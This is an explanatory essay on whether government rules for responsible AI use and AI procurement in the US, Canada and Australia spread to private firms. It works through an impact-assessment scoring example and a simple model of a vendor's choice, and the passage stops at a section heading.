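# Responsible AI Use by Public Agencies and Whether Private Firms Follow

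## What it means for government to set a standard that firms follow

Governments and private firms buy artificial intelligence from many of the same companies, but before using certain systems, a public agency may have to run checks that a private buyer of the same system can skip. Some people think this difference could benefit everyone, because firms may become more careful with AI if the state is careful in public. Whether they do depends on what "follow" means, and on how an agency's conduct could affect a firm that has no obligation to it.

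Identity checks show the difference in duties. When somebody opens an account online, a bank and a benefits agency both need to know that the person is real. Socure, a US company, sells AI models that check this. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Burris (2026) counted 18 of the 20 largest US banks and more than 150 public bodies among Socure's customers. Socure's technology is also supplied to Login.gov, the shared sign-in service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies. Biometric Update's *Xcelerate and Socure win $163M Login.gov identity proofing contract* reports that Xcelerate Solutions, with Socure as its subcontractor, won a five-year order to supply the technology, including AI fraud detection. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, describes an identity check in three steps. The applicant first gives a name,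 address and date of birth. The agency then checks whether those details are genuine, often through an outside company. Finally, it compares them with other evidence, such as a photo ID matched against the person's face.

Suppose GSA and a large bank run the same Socure model. Federal agencies take their rules on AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes this of tools that detect fraud against government services and of biometric checks that control access to benefits. An agency must complete an impact assessment before deploying such a tool, covering expected benefits, costs, data quality and possible effects on privacy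 and civil rights. A reviewer who had no part in developing the tool comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency can avoid these duties if an official explains in writing why the particular use does not meet the definition. Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, and GSA posts its own online.

The bank faces looser requirements. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a faulty quantitative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, describes sound practice in testing and validation but sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management expectations still apply to the excluded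 tools, and banks must also follow other laws on money laundering and lending. The bank may test the model more rigorously than GSA does, but the guidance does not require it to write a federal-style impact assessment or tell the public that the model exists.

### The state as regulator, funder, buyer and user

A government can affect how firms use AI through four roles. As a regulator, it binds firms by law, whether or not they do business with it; the best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. As a funder, it pays for research or supports new companies. As a buyer, it signs contracts that bind only the vendors that choose to sell to it. As a user, it decides how its own staff work with AI, which binds no one else. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* notes that global discussion has focused more on governments as regulators and investors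 than as users.

Whether firms follow is a question about government as a buyer and user of AI. If a statute orders a bank to assess its models, the bank is obeying the law, and we don't need government's example or market power to explain why. Vought makes the same distinction in his rules, which exclude regulation of AI use outside the agencies.

For a long time, governments wrote most of their advice on buying AI for themselves. In *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, published in The Regulatory Review, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez searched 634 "soft law" programmes (principles, strategies and guidelines that no government directly enforces) from 2001 to 2019 and found 86 statements about AI procurement. About 72 percent aimed to guide bodies within the issuer's own sphere, and 22 percent aimed only at outsiders. Anyone who hopes that public buying will steer private firms is therefore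 relying partly on side effects.

### How a public purchase runs

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by government bodies under legal rules on competition, fairness and price. A private company can call a single vendor and sign a contract within a week, whereas an agency buys in stages and can attach conditions about AI at each one. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the stages for US agencies; the details differ in other governments.

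Once an agency has identified a need, it brings together staff who know purchasing, security, privacy and civil rights. They list what could go wrong and make a first judgement on whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. The agency then researches the market, ideally with demonstrations in conditions close to real ones.

The agency next issues a tender, an invitation to vendors to bid. Where practicable, the agency must disclose in the tender that it expects a high-impact use, and it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. A vendor that cannot describe its training data well enough for an impact assessment should learn this before it bids. The agency then compares the bids and, as far as practicable, tests the products itself.

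The contract then turns conditions into obligations. Vought requires it to bar the vendor from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent, and to let the agency test the system regularly on data the vendor cannot see. He only encourages other terms, such as a duty to roll back to the old version of a system if the new one performs badly. Agencies need only consider a clause requiring the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. After the contract is signed, staff monitor the system, ask whether it is still worth its cost and, where practicable, set criteria for retiring it. When the contract ends, the agency has to get its data out in a usable form.

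These purchasing rules exempt common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text. The exemption matters a good deal for spillover to firms because a ministry and a bank are most likely to have this kind of software in common.

### Two meanings of "follow" and three channels

If GSA gets every clause it wants, the bank could benefit in two ways. The vendor might change its product, giving the bank a better-tested and better-documented model without the bank deciding anything. Or the bank, as a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work), might change how it uses the model.

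Vought requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to human review and appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. A vendor can help with the testing and monitoring, but it cannot supply the bank's appeals process. Even if every vendor brought its product up to the federal standard, most of the practices would still be up to the bank.

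A spillover is an effect that a public purchase or rule has on private buyers or users it does not bind. It can reach them through three channels.

In the product channel, a vendor changes the single product it sells to all its customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for federal identity checks includes a level called IAL2, which requires stronger proof of identity. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* reports that ID.me, LexisNexis and Experian had all reached that level well before the government deployed Login.gov. A private customer of these companies may be using a check built to the federal standard without having read it. The effect on private customers is smaller when a vendor makes a separate government edition, as Socure has done with SocureGov RiskOS. How much of what GSA negotiates reaches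 a bank then depends on how much the two editions differ.

In the copying channel, firms adopt a government's rules, forms or contract clauses as their own. The old guidance on model risk is a partial example. Regulators wrote it for banks, but the banks' service providers also relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The government issued that guidance as a regulator, but a company could copy an agency's assessment form in the same way.

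Firms can follow a government's standard only if they can see it. Kimberlee Weatherall, an Australian professor, says that being an "exemplar" takes both high standards and visibility. She and her colleagues tried to map the automated systems that state and local governments use in New South Wales and found the information hard to get. Openness is patchy in the United States too. GSA was to plan public guides to buying AI, but the shared library that may hold agencies' standard contract clauses is open only to the executive branch. A bank that wanted to know which high-impact systems came from its own vendor often couldn't find out, because agencies named a vendor for only 115 of 445, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a third-party register built on official data.

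In the supplier channel, demand from public agencies creates auditors, testers and trained staff whom firms can then hire. Kantara, a private certifier, checks identity services against the federal standard. Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition* describes Kantara's approval of Login.gov. Once such a certifier exists, a bank can ask its own vendor for the same certificate.

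### Responsible use and speculative tools

Responsible AI use means using AI with checks such as prior testing, impact assessment, human review, disclosure and a way to contest errors. Governments differ on which checks they use, so firms have no single public standard to follow. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) surveyed 36 member countries, not including the United States and Germany. All had at least one safeguard, but only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audited systems afterwards and 6 kept an open register of algorithms.

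Within the United States, the core of the list has changed less than one might expect. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the Trump administration's guidance on agency use similar to the Biden memo it replaced. But OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added a requirement that agencies write a set of "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A firm could accept every item on Vought's list and still doubt that this requirement belongs there.

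A tool is speculative if an organisation buys it before there is good evidence that it works for that organisation's purpose, so a tool with a long record elsewhere can still be speculative. Burris reports that in some high-risk populations Socure's models catch up to 99 percent of fraud while verifying as many as 98 percent of legitimate applicants. These are the vendor's best figures, for populations the vendor picked, and an agency with different applicants learns little from them. That is a good reason for agencies to test on their own data, as Vought demands.

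Public buyers can speculate too. In the OECD survey, half of the 36 countries said that evidence of potential savings or efficiency informed their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 reported measuring any impact of their AI systems.

### Caution as delay, caution as testing

People who praise government caution and people who criticise it often mean different things by it. Caution can mean delay, where an agency doesn't buy an AI system, or buys one and doesn't use it, because the rules are unclear or nobody wants to answer for a failure. It can also mean testing and staged use, where the agency starts small, measures the results, and expands the use if they are good. Vought allows for this by exempting pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The OECD recommends something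 similar, and Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* summarises the advice as building experience on uses with large potential benefits and little risk.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tried to reassure "overly cautious" agencies. They had assumed that any AI used in hiring was high-impact, a label that brings a duty to test, and some had evidently treated that duty as a reason to avoid AI. OPM reminded them that the label "is not a prohibition on adoption". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, agreed on that point. But OPM also concluded that AI that helps evaluate applicants generally falls outside the category, and so outside the duty to test, if an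 official independently reviews its work. Anex-Ries objected that such a tool can heavily influence who gets the job and still escape the safeguards.

Whether an agency tests AI or waits is nearly decisive for firms, because an agency that waits gives a bank nothing to copy, while testing may produce results, clauses and experienced people. Biometric Update's *Login.gov records state-level wins amid wider efforts to achieve IAL2 status* reports that GSA tested identity products from Socure and six other companies for bias and planned to publish the study, which any bank choosing among the seven could use. Staged use can also turn into delay, and the OECD warns of a growing number of pilots with little potential to expand.

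### Where the four views part

Some people want government to lead by example. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, describes public services as "a role-model for all", and the OECD holds that governments owe the public a greater duty of care than companies do. Others, including Gutierrez, see government as a large customer that can reward responsible vendors. A more sceptical group would rather legislate, since a law also reaches firms that never sell to the state or look at its forms. Still others want agencies to adopt AI faster, because delay has drawbacks, which the OECD lists as "risks of inaction", and because agencies can teach firms little until they have more experience. These groups disagree about whether firms pay attention to what agencies do, whether vendors need public money enough to change a product for all their customers, how much voluntary imitation achieves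 compared with a law, and whether cautious agencies are mostly testing AI or mostly putting off using it.

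## The case for public caution as an example to firms

Pamela Krzypkowska, writing as research and innovation director at Poland's digital ministry, argued in *AI Implementation as a Pillar of Modern Governance* that governments have "a unique responsibility to lead by example" because the public relies on them to protect its rights and welfare. She thinks governments that use AI ethically also "set a standard for the private sector". If governments build on open foundations and publish the results, companies still unsure how the EU's AI Act applies to them could gain guidance and legal certainty.

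Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Agencies owe due process and service to everyone.
2. Agencies face less competitive pressure than firms do.
3. Agencies can therefore test AI, and disclose how they use it, before firms do.
4. Others can use what agencies learn and publish.
5. Firms will use it, because doing so cuts their own costs and legal risk.

If all of this is true, an agency's caution protects many more people than its own clients.

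Agencies' duty to everyone is the easiest part of the argument to defend. A customer turned down by one bank may try another, but someone whose disability claim fails can't apply to another government. Krzypkowska doesn't discuss competition, but agencies' lack of it is needed to explain why they would go first. An agency that spends six months testing a chatbot won't lose its clients to a faster rival, even if ministers grow impatient.

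The weakest premise is that firms will use what agencies publish. A government that tests its systems and discloses the results can't decide what companies do with them. This premise is also in tension with the premise about competition. If agencies can be cautious because no rival will take their clients, then firms, whose rivals might, have less reason to copy the practices that slow them down. A free questionnaire saves a firm the work of designing one, but the firm must still pay people to fill it in, test the model and hear appeals.

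Whether a firm reduces its legal risk by copying an agency depends on whether the same law covers both. Krzypkowska's point about the AI Act is promising because the Act does cover both, so a company could learn from how a ministry complied. Other public procedures fulfil duties that only governments have, such as giving reasons for an administrative decision, and a firm that copies them may gain no legal protection.

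Krzypkowska's main example also isn't quite an example of caution. Her ministry planned to publish a Polish language model and its data sources for businesses to adapt. A company that builds on that model is using a public asset, and may do so without testing anything. Governments' rules for their own use of AI would give firms more to imitate. Canada's are the most detailed of the three sets below.

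### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and binds about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones that they change significantly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run, administers it.

The list of covered uses in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a tool that reads benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The directive applies even though the officer makes the final decision, because it covers any system that contributes to a decision about a client. It also covers pilots if the results affect real applicants. It does not cover a program that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum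 age of 18.

The department starts the design phase by filling in an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of how an automated system could affect people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data and 52 for the impact on people. The rest are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

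Next comes the score. Say that our benefits tool collects 95 risk points (an invented figure). That is 56 percent of the maximum, which puts the tool in Level III, "high impact", the band from 51 to 75 percent. But if the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 ≈ 48 percent.

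The tool is now in Level II, "moderate impact". Any system that starts between 51 and just under 59 percent can drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

The level then determines many of the department's duties. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Secretariat has since amended.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
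|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
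| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 15 percent deduction could matter a lot to someone applying for the benefit, because at Level II the department could have let the tool decide alone. At Level III an officer had to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve the system. Whatever the level, every department had to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult its lawyers early and tell clients how they could challenge a decision.

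Another oddity in the scoring is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But on risk questions, ignorance makes a system look safer. A department that buys its benefits tool and can't find out from the vendor how the algorithm reaches its results would score fewer risk points than one that asked and got a worrying answer.

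The 2026 page still ties the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement to the system's impact level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments log complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use those logs to fix problems. It also proposed that, before launch, departments send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective. The 2026 page refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 text had one, so at least the summary requirement seems to have been adopted.

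Before launch, the department completes the questionnaire again to check that the answers match the system it built, and publishes the final results on a government website. The government also keeps a public register of where and how federal institutions use AI, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). Anyone may reuse the questionnaire under an open licence.

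Canada has therefore done most of what a government would need to do to set an example for firms. A bank could use the form today, and many of the questions would apply to it, such as where the data came from, whether the algorithm can produce an explanation of its output, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The bank would need to rewrite other parts, such as the questions about legal authority for a programme. It would also have to set its own consequences for each level, since it has no Treasury Board above it to refuse permission.

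### Australia's claim to be an exemplar

Australia's federal government officially aims to set an example in its own use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the policy on that use, wants the policy to position government "as an exemplar in responsible AI use". The first version took effect in September 2024. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported that agencies had 90 days to name accountable officials, who then had to notify the Digital Transformation Agency of any new high-risk use.

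Kimberlee Weatherall, the professor who said that an exemplar needs high standards as well as visibility, found the policy "underwhelming". It said that government should meet a higher standard of ethical behaviour, yet it recommended, rather than required, that agencies train their staff and find out where they were using AI. Weatherall thought that companies would regard both steps as obvious. In August 2024, the National AI Centre and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard for all Australian organisations. She considered its standards far higher and more concrete than anything the federal government had written for itself.

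In 2024 Australia was advising firms to do more than it required of its own departments, which counts against the claim that agencies will go first. Weatherall compares two documents, so we can't tell from the comparison whether firms followed the voluntary standard or whether agencies did more than their policy required. But it does show that a government can give firms a standard without having practised it. Public bodies wrote the voluntary standard too, so a company that followed it would be taking the state's advice rather than copying its behaviour.

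Version 2.0 of the policy, which the government announced in December 2025, addresses much of this criticism. ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology workers, reports that all government staff must now complete responsible AI training within 12 months. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) says that every use case must have an accountable officer and an entry in an internal register. The register deals with Weatherall's complaint that agencies didn't have to know where they used AI. An impact assessment is also now mandatory.

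The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* explains that an agency decides at the design stage whether a proposed use falls within the policy. If it does, the agency must finish an assessment, and act on it, before deployment. It can use the government's own tool, which has 12 sections, or an internal process that rates the risk at least as high. If an agency finds that a benefits tool, for example, is high-risk before any mitigation, a board or senior executive must oversee it, the agency must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency if it goes ahead, and it must then be reviewed at least every 12 months. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to identify which of their existing uses the policy covers and apply it to them.

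The new version does less to make agencies' AI use visible to the public. Weatherall had praised some public bodies for their openness, including the New South Wales transport department, which published a detailed strategy for automated enforcement. But the new register is internal, and agencies report their high-risk uses to another part of government. A company can read Australia's blank assessment form, which may be useful, but the rules alone give it no reason to expect to see a completed one. Firms can learn more from Canada's assessments, which are published.

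### The American rules for high-impact uses

Russell Vought wrote the 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House rules on how federal agencies use AI, to get agencies to adopt AI faster and shed "bureaucratic restrictions". He doesn't present their conduct as a model for business, but firms could still copy the memorandum's safeguards.

According to ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, the memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's several tiers of risk with a single "high-impact" category. A use of AI falls into this category only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. The decision can affect someone's rights or safety, whether they get housing, credit, insurance, schooling or a job, or whether they can use an important public service. It can also affect infrastructure or strategic assets, such as classified information.

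Vought then names 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include robots that could injure someone, medical diagnosis, predictions about criminal suspects, decisions on federal employment and legally binding translation. The list also includes decisions on applications for federal benefits, so the benefits tool would normally count as high-impact without anyone scoring it.

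The seven minimum practices, from testing to public feedback, would then apply to the tool. If the vendor won't reveal the model, staff can test it by sending queries and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The impact assessment must compare the tool with the existing process and consider how using it, or not using it, would likely affect rights. Once the tool is running, the agency must watch for errors and for changes in the data. Staff need training on this system, and it should have a fail-safe where practicable. For applicants who lose a benefit, the agency may use its existing appeals process.

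Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI in question. This requirement does not guarantee compliance, and it allows exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

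The phrase "principal basis" leaves even more room for interpretation. Vought says that a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but also that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being its principal basis. The federal personnel office drew a similar distinction in its hiring advice, reported by FedScoop, which generally exempts AI whose work an official independently reviews. Canada's guide covers software that screens résumés and picks candidates for interview, and it counts a system as covered even if it only shows an officer a score or recommendation. A company that wanted to follow "the government standard" for its own hiring software would therefore find that Canada requires an assessment and the United States often doesn't, which would give it an obvious reason to prefer the American standard.

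Of the three sets of rules, Vought's practices are probably the easiest for a firm to adopt, since they fit on a few pages and most of them make sense in any large organisation. He also requires agencies to share custom-built AI code with one another and, where practicable, to release it to the public, which could help companies directly. But an agency needn't release code if a contract forbids it, and a vendor that wants to keep selling its product will usually want such a contract.

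### Whether any firm has copied them

The argument depends on firms adopting these instruments, and there is very little sign that they have. No company is clearly known to have adopted Canada's questionnaire, Australia's assessment tool or the American minimum practices for its own use of AI.

The closest example is a policy from Allette, a software company. Allette's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025), which governs AI in the company's own products and services, describes itself as "aligned with" the Australian government's policy. Here a firm cites a government's internal rules as a benchmark, but it is only one firm, and the claim of alignment doesn't show which duties Allette adopted or whether it would have acted differently without the government's policy. Allette wrote its policy in August 2025, when the Australian policy was still the thin version that Weatherall had criticised.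 A vendor might also claim alignment mainly to reassure public customers, in which case it is seeking government business rather than following the government's example.

Canada's directive has had longer to spread, because departments have had to comply with it since April 2020. It seems to have influenced other governments. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, names federal institutions and public bodies elsewhere that have drawn on it, but no firms.

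The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors, says in *Procurement and Usage in AI Development* that Canada's assessments influence how developers build models, because developers will try to reduce the risks that the assessments measure. This is plausible, but the group names no product that changed. Its more concrete example is a set of tools for explaining the output of AI models. The tools grew out of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and people outside the military can use them. Firms that do so are benefiting from publicly funded research, and they needn't know or care how cautiously the Pentagon uses AI.

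The best clue to why a firm would read a government's internal rules may come from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body. Its *Policy Summer Reading List* told members that the updated directive might influence companies that use AI to place ads or set budgets, because it offered "an early glimpse" of what the new government might do next. If firms see the directive this way, they are preparing for a law that may one day bind them, and they could lose interest if they stopped expecting one.

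Copying may be more common than the few known cases suggest, because companies seldom publish their internal forms, and a compliance officer who borrowed 20 questions from Canada would have no need to announce it. But a company that adopted a respected public standard would have good reason to advertise it, as Allette did. The Canadian questionnaire has been available for free for more than six years, so one would expect a few more companies to have done the same.

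## The case for using government's purchasing power

If an agency requires its vendor to add a log of every decision, a bank that buys the same software gets the log too. This product channel doesn't depend on firms imitating agencies, the weakest part of the argument from example. But it works only if the vendor agrees to the agency's demand and includes the log in what it sells to other customers.

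People who want governments to use their purchasing power argue that contracts can make the government's own AI more responsible and that private customers will benefit too. They have defended the first claim in far more detail.

### What agencies leave to their vendors

Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency is often making policy when it buys a machine-learning system. Somebody has to decide what the system should predict, which data to train it on, and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Under US administrative law, officials who make such choices are generally expected to give reasons and let the public take part. But if an agency buys the system, the vendor may make the choices, and the law on public contracts mostly lets only losing bidders object.

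Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in Wisconsin used it at sentencing, and a defendant named Loomis challenged this in court. The state said the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but the courts could not establish how gender affected the scores. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that officials had ever deliberated about the role of gender in the scores, and concluded that Wisconsin had left that decision to the vendor.

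Other governments knew just as little about what they had bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programmes that 42 agencies used in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania could supply both its algorithm and a detailed account of how it was developed.

As a remedy, they propose treating these purchases as policymaking, with impact assessments, technical experts inside government and public input. Their argument is about what governments owe their own citizens, and it would hold even if no private firm changed its behaviour.

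### What a contract could demand

Coglianese and Lampmann's *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021) proposes a list of contract terms to address the complaint. It describes a Houston school district that used a private firm's algorithm to evaluate teachers and decide whom to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, the firm claimed that the algorithm was a trade secret, so the district couldn't explain its decisions. The court let the case go forward.

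A better contract would have settled this before anyone sued. Coglianese and Lampmann want vendors to agree to disclose enough to show what an algorithm is for, that it works, and that the agency is using it as intended. This doesn't require the source code, and if a court needs to see a real secret, the vendor can agree in advance to let the judge review it privately. They also suggest that vendors report data breaches, write impact statements and cooperate with audits once or twice a year. They worry that some vendors will write the impact statements without thinking about the problems, so they want auditors to check them against the system.

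Supporters of using government's purchasing power think contracts have practical advantages over legislation. A purchasing officer can add a clause to the next contract without waiting for a legislature, fit it to the agency's needs, and change it when the technology changes.

Someone still has to check vendors' claims. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that federal agencies lacked the staff to evaluate AI and often let vendors decide how to measure their own products. It recommended a standard questionnaire for vendors, hands-on tests before the agency awards a contract, and independent audits afterwards.

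They also compared two ways in which the government enforces technical standards. A software vendor fills in a form about its own product to show that it is accessible to disabled people. A cloud vendor often has to go through FedRAMP, a federal security programme in which the vendor pays an outside assessor to examine its service. An AI programme on the FedRAMP model would do more for private firms than self-reporting would, because they could hire the same assessors. Coglianese and Lampmann similarly thought that an AI audit industry might emerge in time.

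### From the agency's contract to the bank's software

Most writers who make the claim about private customers give it only a few sentences. Coglianese and Lampmann write that vendors facing strict public contracts "may well find that it becomes easier" to adopt the same practices for all their clients. Their evidence is a study of green building in Californian cities, not of AI. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, say that the vendors' response "could also inspire a broader diffusion of best practices". Rubenstein (2021), in a passage of *Acquiring Ethical AI* quoted by Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues, expected that ethical requirements in federal tenders would lead vendors to compete on ethics, though only for federal contracts.

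Another difficulty is that Coglianese and Lampmann write mainly about custom systems. A tool built for one county to rank reports of child abuse has no private buyers, so improving it does not improve a bank's software. The vendor's engineers might bring better habits to their work for private clients, but that effect is weaker than the effect of changing a product that agencies and firms both use, and much harder to observe. The case is stronger for off-the-shelf products.

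The boldest statement comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, Polsky and Doty (2024) assert that "firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions". If this were true of all customers, any condition that a vendor accepted from one would reach the rest. But in the next sentence they say only that technology companies do not want to sell California a system very different from the one they sell New York or Texas. They are also comparing governments with one another, so a vendor could sell one version to all 50 states and another to every bank without contradicting them. Some vendors, such as Socure, already sell government editions.

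Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list purchasing, insurance, auditing and investors' checks as ways markets can govern AI. They call the US military the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion, and argue that its purchasing standards shape what commercial suppliers make. They compare purchasing standards to US medical device approval, in which a device similar to one already on the market gets a quicker review. Purchasing standards could likewise give AI vendors that meet set risk benchmarks easier access to public contracts. The comparison overstates the power of purchasing, because the regulator can keep a device from every buyer in the country, whereas an agency can only refuse to buy for itself.

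A vendor's incentives depend on how much it earns from public customers for the product in question and what it would cost to satisfy them. The budget is also the wrong number for judging those incentives, because it includes soldiers' pay and most of what the military buys isn't AI. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues put federal contracts for services that rely on AI at just over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022. That figure is old, and spending was growing fast, but it is tiny next to the nearly $700 billion a year that Polsky and Doty give for all federal purchases.

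### An illustrative model of the vendor's choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows how those costs affect the outcome. Suppose a vendor earns a profit of P from private customers and G from public ones, and its public customers start requiring something new, such as a detailed log of every decision. Meeting the requirement costs F, and building and maintaining a separate government version costs a further V. If the vendor instead adds the log to the product everyone buys, it loses h in private profit, perhaps because the log slows the software or because private customers used to pay extra for it.

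The vendor can do three things:

- Leave the public market and earn P.
- Sell a separate government version and earn P + G − F − V.
- Put the condition into one product for everyone and earn P + G − F − h.

A vendor does better selling one product to all its customers than making a separate version for government if h is less than V. It does better selling that one product than leaving the government market if G is greater than F + h. Private customers get the standard only if both conditions hold.

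Let P be 900, F be 20 and V be 30. The table shows what happens as the other two numbers change.

| Public profit and private loss | Leave | Separate version | One product | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 100, h = 10 | 900 | 950 | 970 | One product |
| G = 100, h = 50 | 900 | 950 | 930 | Separate version |
| G = 15, h = 10 | 900 | 865 | 885 | Leave |

The government is an equally large customer in the first two rows, and the agency gets its log in both, but the bank gets one only in the first. Making the government a larger customer wouldn't help the bank in the second row, because G adds the same amount to both ways of serving the public market. Even with G at 10,000, the vendor would save 20 by building a separate version. A small public customer can be enough if the condition costs the vendor little. With h at 10, G only has to exceed 30, about 3 percent of the vendor's profit.

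A large private market can weaken the bank's influence over a vendor. A loss of 10 is about 1 percent of a private profit of 900. If a vendor ten times as large lost the same share, h would be 100, and a separate version would be cheaper at 30. The largest AI companies may therefore be the least likely to change their main product for a government, unless a second version also costs them much more to maintain.

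Governments can respond by choosing conditions that private customers won't mind, which keeps h low, and by refusing to buy a government-only version. With that refusal, the vendor in the second row would earn 930 by changing the shared product and 900 by leaving the public market, so it would change the product. The size of the public market would then matter again, since a vendor that earned less than 70 from it would leave. However, purchasing law may not let an agency dictate what a vendor sells to other customers.

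Small governments can also agree on one standard. Suppose five cities are each worth 15 to the vendor, and complying with a city's requirements costs 20. If each city wants something different, none is worth the cost of complying. If all five want the same log, they are worth 75 together, and the vendor earns 945 by offering one product, compared with 900 if it leaves. This is the best reading of Polsky and Doty's point about jurisdictions. The same logic is behind the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies started in 2023 by San José, where Doty works.

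### A vendor can also refuse

The model assumes that the agency would rather lose the vendor than drop the condition. If the vendor expects the agency to give in, the vendor can refuse the condition and keep P + G, or 1,000, more than any of the three options yields. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that asked a translation software vendor how accurate its translations were, to compare bids. The vendor replied that the figure was proprietary.

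Agencies also often fail to ask vendors for responsible AI terms. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 percent were standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, and about 2.4 percent dealt with fairness and accountability. That last share is roughly 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts had no provision of this kind.

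Michigan's experience shows what can go wrong when a state buys software without requiring safeguards. Its unemployment agency hired a company in 2013 to build a system that included fraud detection, and within two years the system had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari report that the contract had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. The ten-year contract that Michigan signed for a replacement, after the first system had failed, had no meaningful provisions for them either.

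Kim and Kesari put the average length of a state AI contract at seven years and say that states have little chance to negotiate after signing, so a state that leaves a clause out may have to wait years to add it. They see all this as a reason to use contracts more, and they may be right, since an agency that never asked for a log doesn't know whether the vendor would have agreed. But it also means that most of the case for purchasing power rests on what contracts could do. In an abstract that Law and Technology Workshop (2025) circulated, the legal scholar Giulia Cusenza similarly objects that scholars have largely overlooked whether the contracts work, though they widely agree that purchasing is a powerful way to influence government's own use of AI.

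### When private customers want the same thing

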